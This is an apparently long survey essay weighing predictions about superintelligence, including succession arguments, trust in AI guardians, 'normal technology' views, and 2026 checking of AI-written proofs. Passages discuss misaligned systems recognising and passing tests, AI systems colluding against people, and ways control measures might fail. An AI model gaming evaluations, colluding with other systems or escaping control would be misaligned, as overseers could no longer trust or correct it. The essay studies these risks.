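*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) gives a much more detailed account of how life could improve. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a "powerful AI" each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects it to achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100.

Amodei does not expect a thousand years of progress in a week, because intelligence is only one of the things research needs. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five limits on what extra intelligence can do:

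- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and one experiment often has to finish before the next can begin.
- Some data does not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too chaotic to predict. If errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise add only ten days.
- Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, and an aligned AI would respect many of these limits.
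- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

A clever enough AI could eventually work around some of these limits, for example by developing cell tests to replace slow animal tests. Amodei therefore expects the limits to slow progress most at the start.

He still expects a tenfold gain because he thinks biology is short of talent. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that together these drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

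The CRISPR example shows that people can overlook a discovery for decades, but not how many others remain, because biologists recognise a missed opportunity only after someone has taken it. Amodei's estimate also depends on slow experiments taking up very little of the work. By the formula given earlier, a project can go ten times faster only if waiting makes up less than a tenth of its original time.

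Amodei argues that clinical trials, which look like the hardest part to speed up, take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and doctors need a large study to tell such a small benefit from chance. A trial needs only about a hundredth as many patients to detect an effect ten times as large. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

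Some of Amodei's predictions go further than his own method easily supports. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century, and the 95% reduction he considers possible would take almost 150 years. He also suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150 years, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. Much of that gain came from preventing child deaths. He accepts that slowing ageing is a different problem, and that people might not know within the decade whether efforts to slow it had worked.

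A critic on the LessWrong page *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay just above the level of the best humans for five to ten years, without explaining why it would stop there. Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself but thinks the five limits would reduce the effect. This is a reasonable answer about the speed of medicine, but it doesn't settle whether people could still control the AI, since a system could become much better at deceiving them without any animal experiments.

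Amodei is less confident about politics and work than about biology. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that most people could no longer earn a living by working. Governments might pay everyone an income, or AI systems might run the economy and give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding, based on values that came from humans. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, takes the essay to mean that loving, paternalistic machines would replace people in everything essential. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, reports that Amodei rejected a similar charge in November 2026 and said that democratic processes should govern AI. Amodei's essay describes what happens if everything goes right, and he left most of the dangers for a later one, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

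### What people would do when nothing needs them

Amodei doubts that people have to be useful to lead meaningful lives. Most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys swimming and video games, although neither produces anything.

Bostrom had considered a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia*, also published in 2024. He assumes that people have solved alignment and their main political problems, and that technology has become about as good as it can get. Losing their jobs might not trouble people much, since they already fill their weekends with hobbies. But technology would make many hobbies pointless too. Someone who runs to stay fit could take a drug with the same effect, and someone who studies to gain knowledge could have a machine put it directly into her brain. Machines might even be better than parents at bringing up children.

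Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain. People could still feel pleasure, notice beautiful things and do some activities for their own sake. They could also set goals that only they can reach. A golfer wants to hit the ball into the hole herself, with a club, so a machine can't do it for her. Other purposes depend on other people. A man who has promised to play the violin at his sister's wedding has to play it himself, even if a robot would play better.

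None of these activities requires people to keep pace with AI, and chess players have gone on playing for decades after losing to computers. Bostrom deliberately leaves aside how people would reach such a world or make sure it lasted. A person could do everything he describes under Tegmark's benevolent dictator. Bostrom therefore gives a good answer to the fear that life without work would be empty, but he does not try to answer the fear of having no say.

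### Which decisions can wait

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that not everything depends on alignment, because an aligned AI could still help a small group seize a country or build a terrible weapon. Many people who expect superintelligence think instead that a misaligned system would permanently disempower humanity and an aligned one would solve all of humanity's other problems.

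In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect technology to accelerate while people and institutions do not. To illustrate this, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In their version, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the president's team had had only 24 hours to decide, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

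MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another way to picture this, in which technology develops at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help people use that time well, though people would still need some of it to listen to the advice and decide whether to trust it.

With so little time, it matters which decisions people can safely leave until they have a superintelligence to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse's test comes down to three questions:

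1. Will the problem arrive before there is AI that can help to solve it?
2. Will the chance to solve it pass before then, even if the problem itself comes later?
3. Could work done now make the AI's help arrive sooner, improve it, or give more people access to it?

If the answer to all three is no, the problem can wait. A chemist who searches by hand for new drugs today will gain little if AI soon does the same work much faster. But a group of people could use AI to seize power early, because AI can more easily help powerful people take over a country than take it over alone. If the group then also controlled the superintelligence, nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

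Settling other stars is a less obvious case. Nobody is likely to do it before superintelligence exists, so the answer to the first question is no. The answer to the second is yes, because the first to leave could gain a permanent advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Sun gives off enough energy in less than a minute to launch ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light. Later rivals could never catch them, and whoever reached a star first might find it easy to defend.

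Countries would therefore have to agree early that nobody may send such probes without wide approval. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted almost 60 years, and countries may negotiate new agreements around 2027. Once everyone has promised to wait, people can leave the question of who should get which stars until superintelligent advisers can help them answer it. The test can therefore split a single problem into a part to settle now and a part to leave for later.

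Deals to share power also have to be made before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of all power to a 20% chance of all of it. For example, if a country values power at the square root of its share, the guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.20. Once one country has won, it no longer gains anything by sharing. The deal would then depend on the winner keeping its word when nobody could force it to, and trusting a superintelligent guardian poses the same problem.

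### The case for letting AI replace people

Some people would accept or even welcome the future that Tegmark calls "descendants", in which AI replaces humanity. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for wanting to stop digital minds from taking over, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Musk seems to have moved towards Page's view. In an October 2026 post, quoted in the philosopher Émile Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software).

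The best argument for succession, which requires no contempt for people, begins with the claim that whether a life matters cannot depend on its being human, since intelligent aliens would matter too. What counts must be something like the ability to feel, think, love and create. AI might one day have these abilities to a much greater degree than people, and it could live longer than any human and in places where no human could survive. A universe full of such minds might contain far more of what makes human lives worth living. On this view, people could be proud of their AI successors, as parents usually are when their children outdo them.

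Dan Faggella, who organised a symposium on the subject in New York in 2025, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He asks why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could carry it much further. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes the related thought that standing in the way of something better could look like parochial selfishness, especially given how much injustice and suffering people have left in the world. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* adds that anyone who says what makes a life valuable has to admit that something other than a human might have more of it. It would then be a mistake to reject every possible form of succession in advance.

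This argument fails if AI is not conscious, and nobody knows how to find out whether it is. A company researcher at the symposium told Vox's reporter that the human spirit would live on because AI had learned from human writing. But AI could preserve that writing without experiencing any of it. If machines that felt nothing replaced people, nobody would be left to experience anything or to realise that the replacement had been a mistake.

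Even if AI were conscious, the argument for succession would favour creating more minds, which does not require getting rid of people. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Shapiro, who once believed in succession, still takes seriously the point that nothing in physics keeps humans ahead of machines. But being less capable than someone else is not normally a reason to die, and the universe has room for both humans and machines.

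Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, doubts that both would last. Torres distinguishes people who want to build successors from scratch from those who reject this and want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres expects ordinary humans to die out in either case, because they would be useless to the new rulers and would use up resources. This is possible, but less obvious than Torres thinks. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that captured the rest would give up very little by leaving people their share, though it would still have to care about them a little to do so.

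Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, replies that value is always value to someone, and people are valuable to themselves. This explains why people can refuse to make way for AI without being prejudiced, but it does not show that creating AI minds would be wrong, since their lives could be valuable to them. The remaining disagreement is whether it is a loss when a happy mind is never created. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible, whoever has it, thinks it is, while someone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody thinks it is not.

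Torres draws a similar distinction, between the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct. Torres holds, with some qualifications, that only the process can be bad, because it causes suffering and early deaths. By this standard, an AI that killed more than eight billion people would cause the worst catastrophe possible. People who knew that everyone was about to die would also feel a despair that other disasters do not bring. On this view, extinction would not be bad if it happened because everyone freely decided not to have children.

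Other philosophers think being extinct is a further loss, since nobody would be left to finish the work of science, tell jokes or remember the dead. Supporters of succession can answer that AI would carry on at least some of this. A few writers define "humanity" broadly enough to include AI descendants. Two people may therefore agree that humanity must not go extinct even though one of them is happy for AI to replace every human being.

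The people who would disappear have not agreed to this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that Page and Sutton want to play dice with humanity's future and that he thinks this should be a crime. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that their ideas spread partly because they ease the discomfort of building something that might end humanity. That may explain why some people believe these ideas, but it doesn't affect whether they are right.

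### Whether people could trust a superintelligent guardian

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco consider handing control to a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told her he would not choose this, but he saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying. She also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how people could ever determine that.

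Tests help only if a bad guardian is less likely to pass them than a good one. Suppose half of the systems a company might build would be good guardians. If good ones always pass a test and bad ones pass 10% of the time, a system that passes has a 91% chance of being good. But models can sometimes recognise a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and a bad system that recognises the test might pass 95% of the time. A system that passes would then have a 51% chance of being good, compared with 50% before the test.

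People might be unable to take power back from a bad guardian that was far more capable than they were. A good guardian would presumably return power when asked, so they would need force only against a bad one, which would also be the most likely to stop them.

One reply is to settle the AI's values while people can still examine and correct it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance what an AI should do in rare, dangerous situations, such as when the President gives an order that may conflict with the Constitution. The AI might also refuse to help anyone seize power, even by legal means. If other countries could verify that a system had these values, they would have some reason to trust the country that owned it. An AI built to honour a power-sharing deal could even hold the winner to it after the winner no longer wanted to share.

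Checking a superintelligence's predecessor this way is easier than checking the superintelligence itself, but the values still have to be right and survive as the system grows. Ernest Davis, who disputed Bostrom's account of machine morality, said he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself. A guardian that can improve its values may go wrong in ways nobody could foresee, but one with the fixed values of 1700 might have protected slavery forever.

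Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, would rather have billions of AI systems working for eight billion people than a single AI guardian. If one system tried to cheat its user, another might expose it, and no system could rule alone. People would not need to match the systems' abilities, as long as enough of them kept working in people's interest.

However, a balance of power does not always protect the weak. Small countries have often survived because their powerful neighbours did not trust one another. But in the eighteenth century Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to divide Poland, and by 1795 it no longer existed as a state. AI systems might likewise find it easier to make a deal with one another than to fight over people. Even systems that remained loyal to their owners could pull them into the competition that drives gradual disempowerment.

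Legal rights might give AI systems a reason to leave people alone. Robin Hanson has argued that people should care less about whether machines share their values and more about whether both live under the same laws. Young workers could rob pensioners but usually do not, because the laws that protect pensioners' savings also protect the workers' own. AI systems that traded with one another would need property rights too, and might hesitate to weaken them by robbing people.

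But laws protect people only as long as somebody powerful enough enforces them. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux, but it took the land nine years later, after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation, but the Sioux have refused the money and still do not have the land.

These protections could work together. A few systems with good values could enforce laws that the others had reasons to accept, and people could set this up while they still had the power to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the alternatives he has seen to letting AI take charge would either fall apart or be even worse. He concludes that the only less doomed plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence at all, though he would welcome a better one.

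## 2019 to 2026: the case that people will go on setting the pace

Some writers argue that people with ever better tools will go on directing what AI does, even where it outperforms them. They doubt that people will need guardians, treaties or legal rights for machines, which are meant for people who have already fallen behind.

The best-known case that people will go on setting the pace is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. The word does not imply a small effect, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They say they do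 not know what will follow the advanced AI they describe, just as someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

### Three speeds of progress

Their essay separates invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption (people and organisations putting the products to use). In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides adoption into an early stage and a later one, in which organisations adapt to the technology, and lists what slows each stage:

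| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much it helps users | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, laws and social norms |

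A model that passes the bar exam shows progress in the first row, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. The last row can take longest. When factories first bought electric motors, many owners just replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

Narayanan cites figures showing that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is consistent with AI saving a quarter of those hours.

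Slow adoption also holds back the earlier stages. AI companies have already used most of what a model can learn from the internet, so in Narayanan's view AI now has to learn by doing. A self-driving car, for example, can practise only on roads where people let it drive, and self-driving took decades.

Suppose a new method takes five years to invent, five more to turn into products and another twenty to spread. If AI made invention ten times faster, the full effect would arrive after 25.5 years instead of 30. The slower stages limit the overall speed, just as slow experiments limit a fast mind, and this is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades.

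The argument fits a hospital or a tax office well, but it fits AI companies much less well, because they can start using a new model on the day they finish training it. Those companies are also where recursive self-improvement would happen. An AI agent might also require less reorganisation than the electric motor did, if it can operate existing software the way a new employee would.

### Intelligence is not power

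*AI as Normal Technology* makes the second part of the case by distinguishing intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. As in Grace's comparison with the Stone Age, people owe most of their power to shared tools and knowledge rather than to better brains. AI adds to that power as long as people decide what it may do.

MIRI argued that survival depends on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would also stop capability from turning into power, using methods that engineers and computer security experts already know. A company can give a program access only to the files its task requires, log what it does and have someone audit the log. It can also install a circuit breaker like the one on American stock exchanges, which halts trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7% in a day. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening,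 which satisfies Wiener's condition about timing even if nobody understands the fall when it begins. But a very capable system might do its damage without triggering the breaker.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so self-improvement alone cannot remove them. A model does not gain a bank account or a licence to practise medicine by rewriting its own code, though people could give it both. Waiting a day for a manager to approve each decision is also an external limit, and competition gives a firm a reason to remove it.

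If the limits hold, Narayanan expects most human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He points out that the Industrial Revolution also redefined nearly all work. He uses radiology to show how jobs survive. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but forecasts now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he does not credit the profession's survival to any skill at which radiologists still beat AI. The example is therefore better evidence that people keep their jobs than that they keep pace with AI.

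He also divides the limits on human performance into three kinds, and concludes that "most tasks aren't like chess," where people lose because they cannot calculate enough. In writing, the task itself sets the limit, so it may not be possible to do much better than the best human work. In medical research, nobody yet has the necessary knowledge.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly defend two of the four abilities, checking and intervening in time. They concede that people without tools cannot compete with AI at tasks like chess, and their methods of control mostly don't require a full understanding of the system. They also expect people who use AI to remain competitive, which is harder to reconcile with the experiments in which the human partner added less as the AI improved.

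### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor are not certain that AI will stay a normal technology, so they look for policies that would help either way. They favor resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. They oppose relying on nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because they think it would concentrate power in governments and large companies. They also think it would make the shock more sudden if the technology spread anyway, because everyone else would have had no practice defending themselves.

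Narayanan's programme includes protecting the free press and fair labour markets, widening the use of AI, and funding things that become more valuable as automation spreads, such as training, open data and energy supply. Much of this would be worth having in almost any future. A town that has practised restoring its water supply by hand is better off whether a hacker, a storm or an AI shuts down the pumps.

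Resilience works for harm that leaves somebody able to recover. It offers little protection against an AI that takes power permanently, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to that case is that it is unlikely. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. The opposite mistake, treating a dangerous AI as normal, could be worse still because it might be impossible to reverse. How far to rely on resilience therefore depends on how likely a permanent takeover is. Their essay gives no probability for that and describes what they consider the median outcome.

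### Superhuman services without a superhuman agent

Although Eric Drexler had disagreed with Vinge about whether people could safely confine superhuman machines, he accepted in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI would come to exceed people at every task, including AI research. But he expected companies to deliver this ability as many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited resources and time. A service that translates a book, for example, stops when the translation is finished and has no plans that switching it off would disrupt.

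AI services would include the development of new services. AI research could then become very fast without any single system rewriting itself, because some programs would propose designs, others would test them, and people would choose which to build. For a large project, people could ask several systems for plans and use others to check those plans for faults. Drexler argued that collusion would be difficult among such systems if they differed from one another, shared no memory and had no information about which other systems were involved.

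Drexler almost entirely gives up the claim that people can compete with superintelligent AI, and much of the claim that they can understand it, since they would not need to know how a service reached its result. He argues that people can still check the AI's work and intervene, because each task ends and they can look at the result before ordering the next one.

Only part of this picture has come true. People do give AI many separate tasks, and companies run many copies side by side. But companies have built these products mostly on a few very general models, and they sell agents that work for long periods with little supervision. A task with a time limit can also be large. An agent told to "run this company until the end of March" could do a lot of irreversible harm before then.

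### An economy of tools

The philosopher Magnus Vinding rejects the picture of a machine that suddenly starts improving itself. He argues that people and machines have long been improving one another. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he takes an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design its chips, and the better chips make those computers faster. Intel has had this feedback loop for decades, yet Naam observes that the company's growth slowed as it became larger.

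Vinding adds that Intel is a small part of the world economy and depends on the rest of it. If a million times as many programmers appeared tomorrow, chip production and energy would soon limit what they could do. He therefore asks whether the whole economy can explode, rather than whether intelligence can. He is sceptical because computing power grew exponentially for many decades while economic growth stayed fairly stable or fell slightly.

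Vinding argues that most talk of superintelligence confuses high cognitive ability with the ability to achieve goals. If everyone woke up with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. Many machines already reach 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, and one at 25% can double its efficiency only twice.

People could still build more of those machines. AI can also improve without new chips, because researchers keep finding algorithms that need less computing power. Intel's record is weak evidence of how far that improvement could go, since human engineers still made most of the company's important decisions.

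Vinding argues that people can compete, if "people" means humanity together with its machines. He concedes that machines have beaten unaided people at many cognitive tasks for years. But an economy can become more capable while the people in it lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a case in which the combined system keeps improving while people contribute less and less.

### Measuring people by the wrong standard

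*The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, a 2024 *Noema* essay by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, argues that calling a machine "superhuman" because it completes tasks faster or better leaves out most of what it is to be human. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A nurse who sits with a frightened patient produces little by that measure. Vallor thinks the machine has not exceeded what matters in the nurse, because it feels nothing and cares about nobody.

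She accepts that people can lose to machines on measured tasks but denies that losing makes them inferior. Of the four abilities, her argument best supports understanding, if that includes knowing from experience why a decision matters to the people it affects. It doesn't show that people can check a machine or stop it. A system could take control of a power grid without feeling anything, just as Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner.

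Her objection matters more for disempowerment. People who believe a machine is better than they are in every respect may hand over decisions without being forced to. If being good at a task does not by itself give anyone the right to decide, people have a reason to keep those decisions, although competition may still put them at a disadvantage if they do.

### How the predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted change over decades, so the twenty months since their essay appeared are too short a time to confirm or refute the prediction. They also warned readers not to treat the latest model as a test. Interest in their essay rose after the release of GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In their guide, they suggested that readers who changed their minds for this reason might have misunderstood the thesis, which is mostly about what happens after a model leaves the laboratory.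 By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute the thesis.

Some observers still see ordinary adoption. In a talk to historians in November 2026, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, one speaker described people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", though this was a judgement and not a measurement. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* makes the more basic objection that ordinary adoption would not show AI to be a normal technology, because a technology's effects may arrive gradually at first and still end up unlike those of any earlier one.

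Mathematics is the clearest problem for the claim that most tasks are not like chess. AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The framework can explain part of this, because mathematics lacks most of the speed limits in Narayanan's table: mathematicians don't have to protect patients, rearrange factories or wait for laws. But by the same reasoning, other fields where results are quick and cheap to test should also change quickly, including parts of AI research.

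The 2025 essay simply rejected a "fast takeoff", but Narayanan has since stated his position more cautiously. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, and he denies that any milestone in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. The reason, as Downes (2026) summarises it, is that the bottlenecks are in decisions, testing and other steps that people have to complete outside the laboratory.

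He also acknowledged that AI was changing software engineering and AI research before law or journalism, the fields he had expected to advise. He ended with a vision of "co-superintelligence", in which people and AI together do what neither could do alone.

Because of the added condition, someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept nearly everything Narayanan says about the years before it. The remaining dispute is whether automating AI research would produce the discontinuity.

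### Patel changes his mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called himself "moderately bearish in the short term" about how fast AI would advance. AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He reasoned that this effort would be pointless if the companies were close to an AI that could learn on the job as people do.

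By November 2026 Patel had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could happen as early as 2027.

His first reason is that AI already speeds up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude's share rose quickly, but the work did not necessarily speed up as much. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else stayed the same, the work as a whole would go only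 about 1.35 times as fast. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October.

His second reason comes from mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that even without that ability, AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize. He thinks the limitation matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want to understand, so solving problems is only part of their goal, whereas an AI company is satisfied with a recipe that trains better models. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be very valuable.

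Many listeners objected to Patel's claims about recursive self-improvement. One, who used AI at work every day and saw no sign of it, asked whether Patel had a real job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 cannot do his video editor's job. But he argues that an AI good only at AI research could still discover how to build one that learns like a person. He imagines such an AI making as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

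Cindy Wu raised a harder objection, that most of the work is choosing what to measure and that a better score may only reflect reward hacking. Patel answered that AI researchers have many good measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also paid for a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

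This is a reasonable answer for the early stages of training. It is less convincing for an AI meant to run a company or plan a policy, because the measure would have to capture success that nobody can observe for years. A model could do well at unfamiliar video games and still be bad at those jobs.

### Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the feedback loop may stop sooner. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November. Erdil said they disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed but AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to use it, and each improvement helps them find the next. The loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements to fit about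 ten years of progress into six months.

Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. He gave it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Patel summarizes his estimate as around 20% before 2029. Kokotajlo's estimate is above 50%. Hanson raised a similar doubt in 2008, when he expected slower factors to restrain faster ones. Vinding's bottlenecks in hardware and energy are examples of such slower factors.

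Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but his forecasts have also become much earlier. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his earlier median for American economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045. These dates are for different milestones, so they are not exactly comparable. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he accepted that some of his earlier predictions had been too conservative, particularly about mathematics. A later reviewer of *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion that included Erdil, also found that progress had been substantially faster than in his median scenario.

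Given his record, his present forecast may still be too slow, but forecasters who expected faster progress have made mistakes too. The same reviewer thought Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 were somewhat too aggressive.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that either one called for a serious plan. A one-in-five chance of AI surpassing every human expert within about two years is too high to count as a forecast that people will set the pace. The two differ most on what happens if the explosion does not come. In that case, Erdil expects more than a decade in which people would still have work that AI cannot do and some time to adapt.

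An explosion in the coming year would support Kokotajlo's forecast more strongly than a year without one would support Erdil's. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automatic that year. Suppose someone trusts both men equally and takes the probability of an explosion in 2027 to be 7% on Erdil's view and 50% on Kokotajlo's. If an explosion happens, that person should put 88% of their trust in Kokotajlo. If it doesn't, their trust in Erdil should rise only to 65%, because that outcome also had a 50% chance on Kokotajlo's view.

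## 2026: where AI output outran human checking, and where it did not

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the years ahead, but by the end of 2026 AI had done enough work to test part of the premise that people cannot keep up. It had solved open mathematical problems, found flaws in widely used software and carried out AI research. None of the systems involved was a superintelligence, so their work can't settle how people would cope with one. But people can now compare how much AI produces with how much of it they manage to understand, check and act on.

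### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so the 372 are roughly one in eleven. Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

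A mathematician who checked one manuscript every week, without holidays, would need almost 14 years to check them all. Hundreds of mathematicians could share the work, but usually only specialists can judge a research paper, and they have their own papers to write.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three to one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

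Three of the 722 papers, less than half a percent, were withdrawn within a day, but the number with serious mistakes could be much higher. The case also shows how errors can spread when a model builds one result on another. The mistake was in a paper that the two later ones depended on, so a reader who checked only those two might have found every step sound.

Checking had kept up in August, when OpenAI published ten results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote each argument in a form a computer could check. Many of the October papers came without computer-checkable proofs, including the three that OpenAI withdrew.

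### What a proof checker leaves to people

OpenAI used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. But *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, explains that people still have to find out what the computer has verified.

About 45% of the October papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Buzzard considers that impressive in itself, and notes that OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem.

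Code can also state something slightly different from what its author meant. Buzzard's example is two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it.

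An expert can spot that mistake easily, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The file with the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. To know what the theorem states, a person would have to read only the roughly 5,600 lines that contain the definitions, about 2% of the code. But Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

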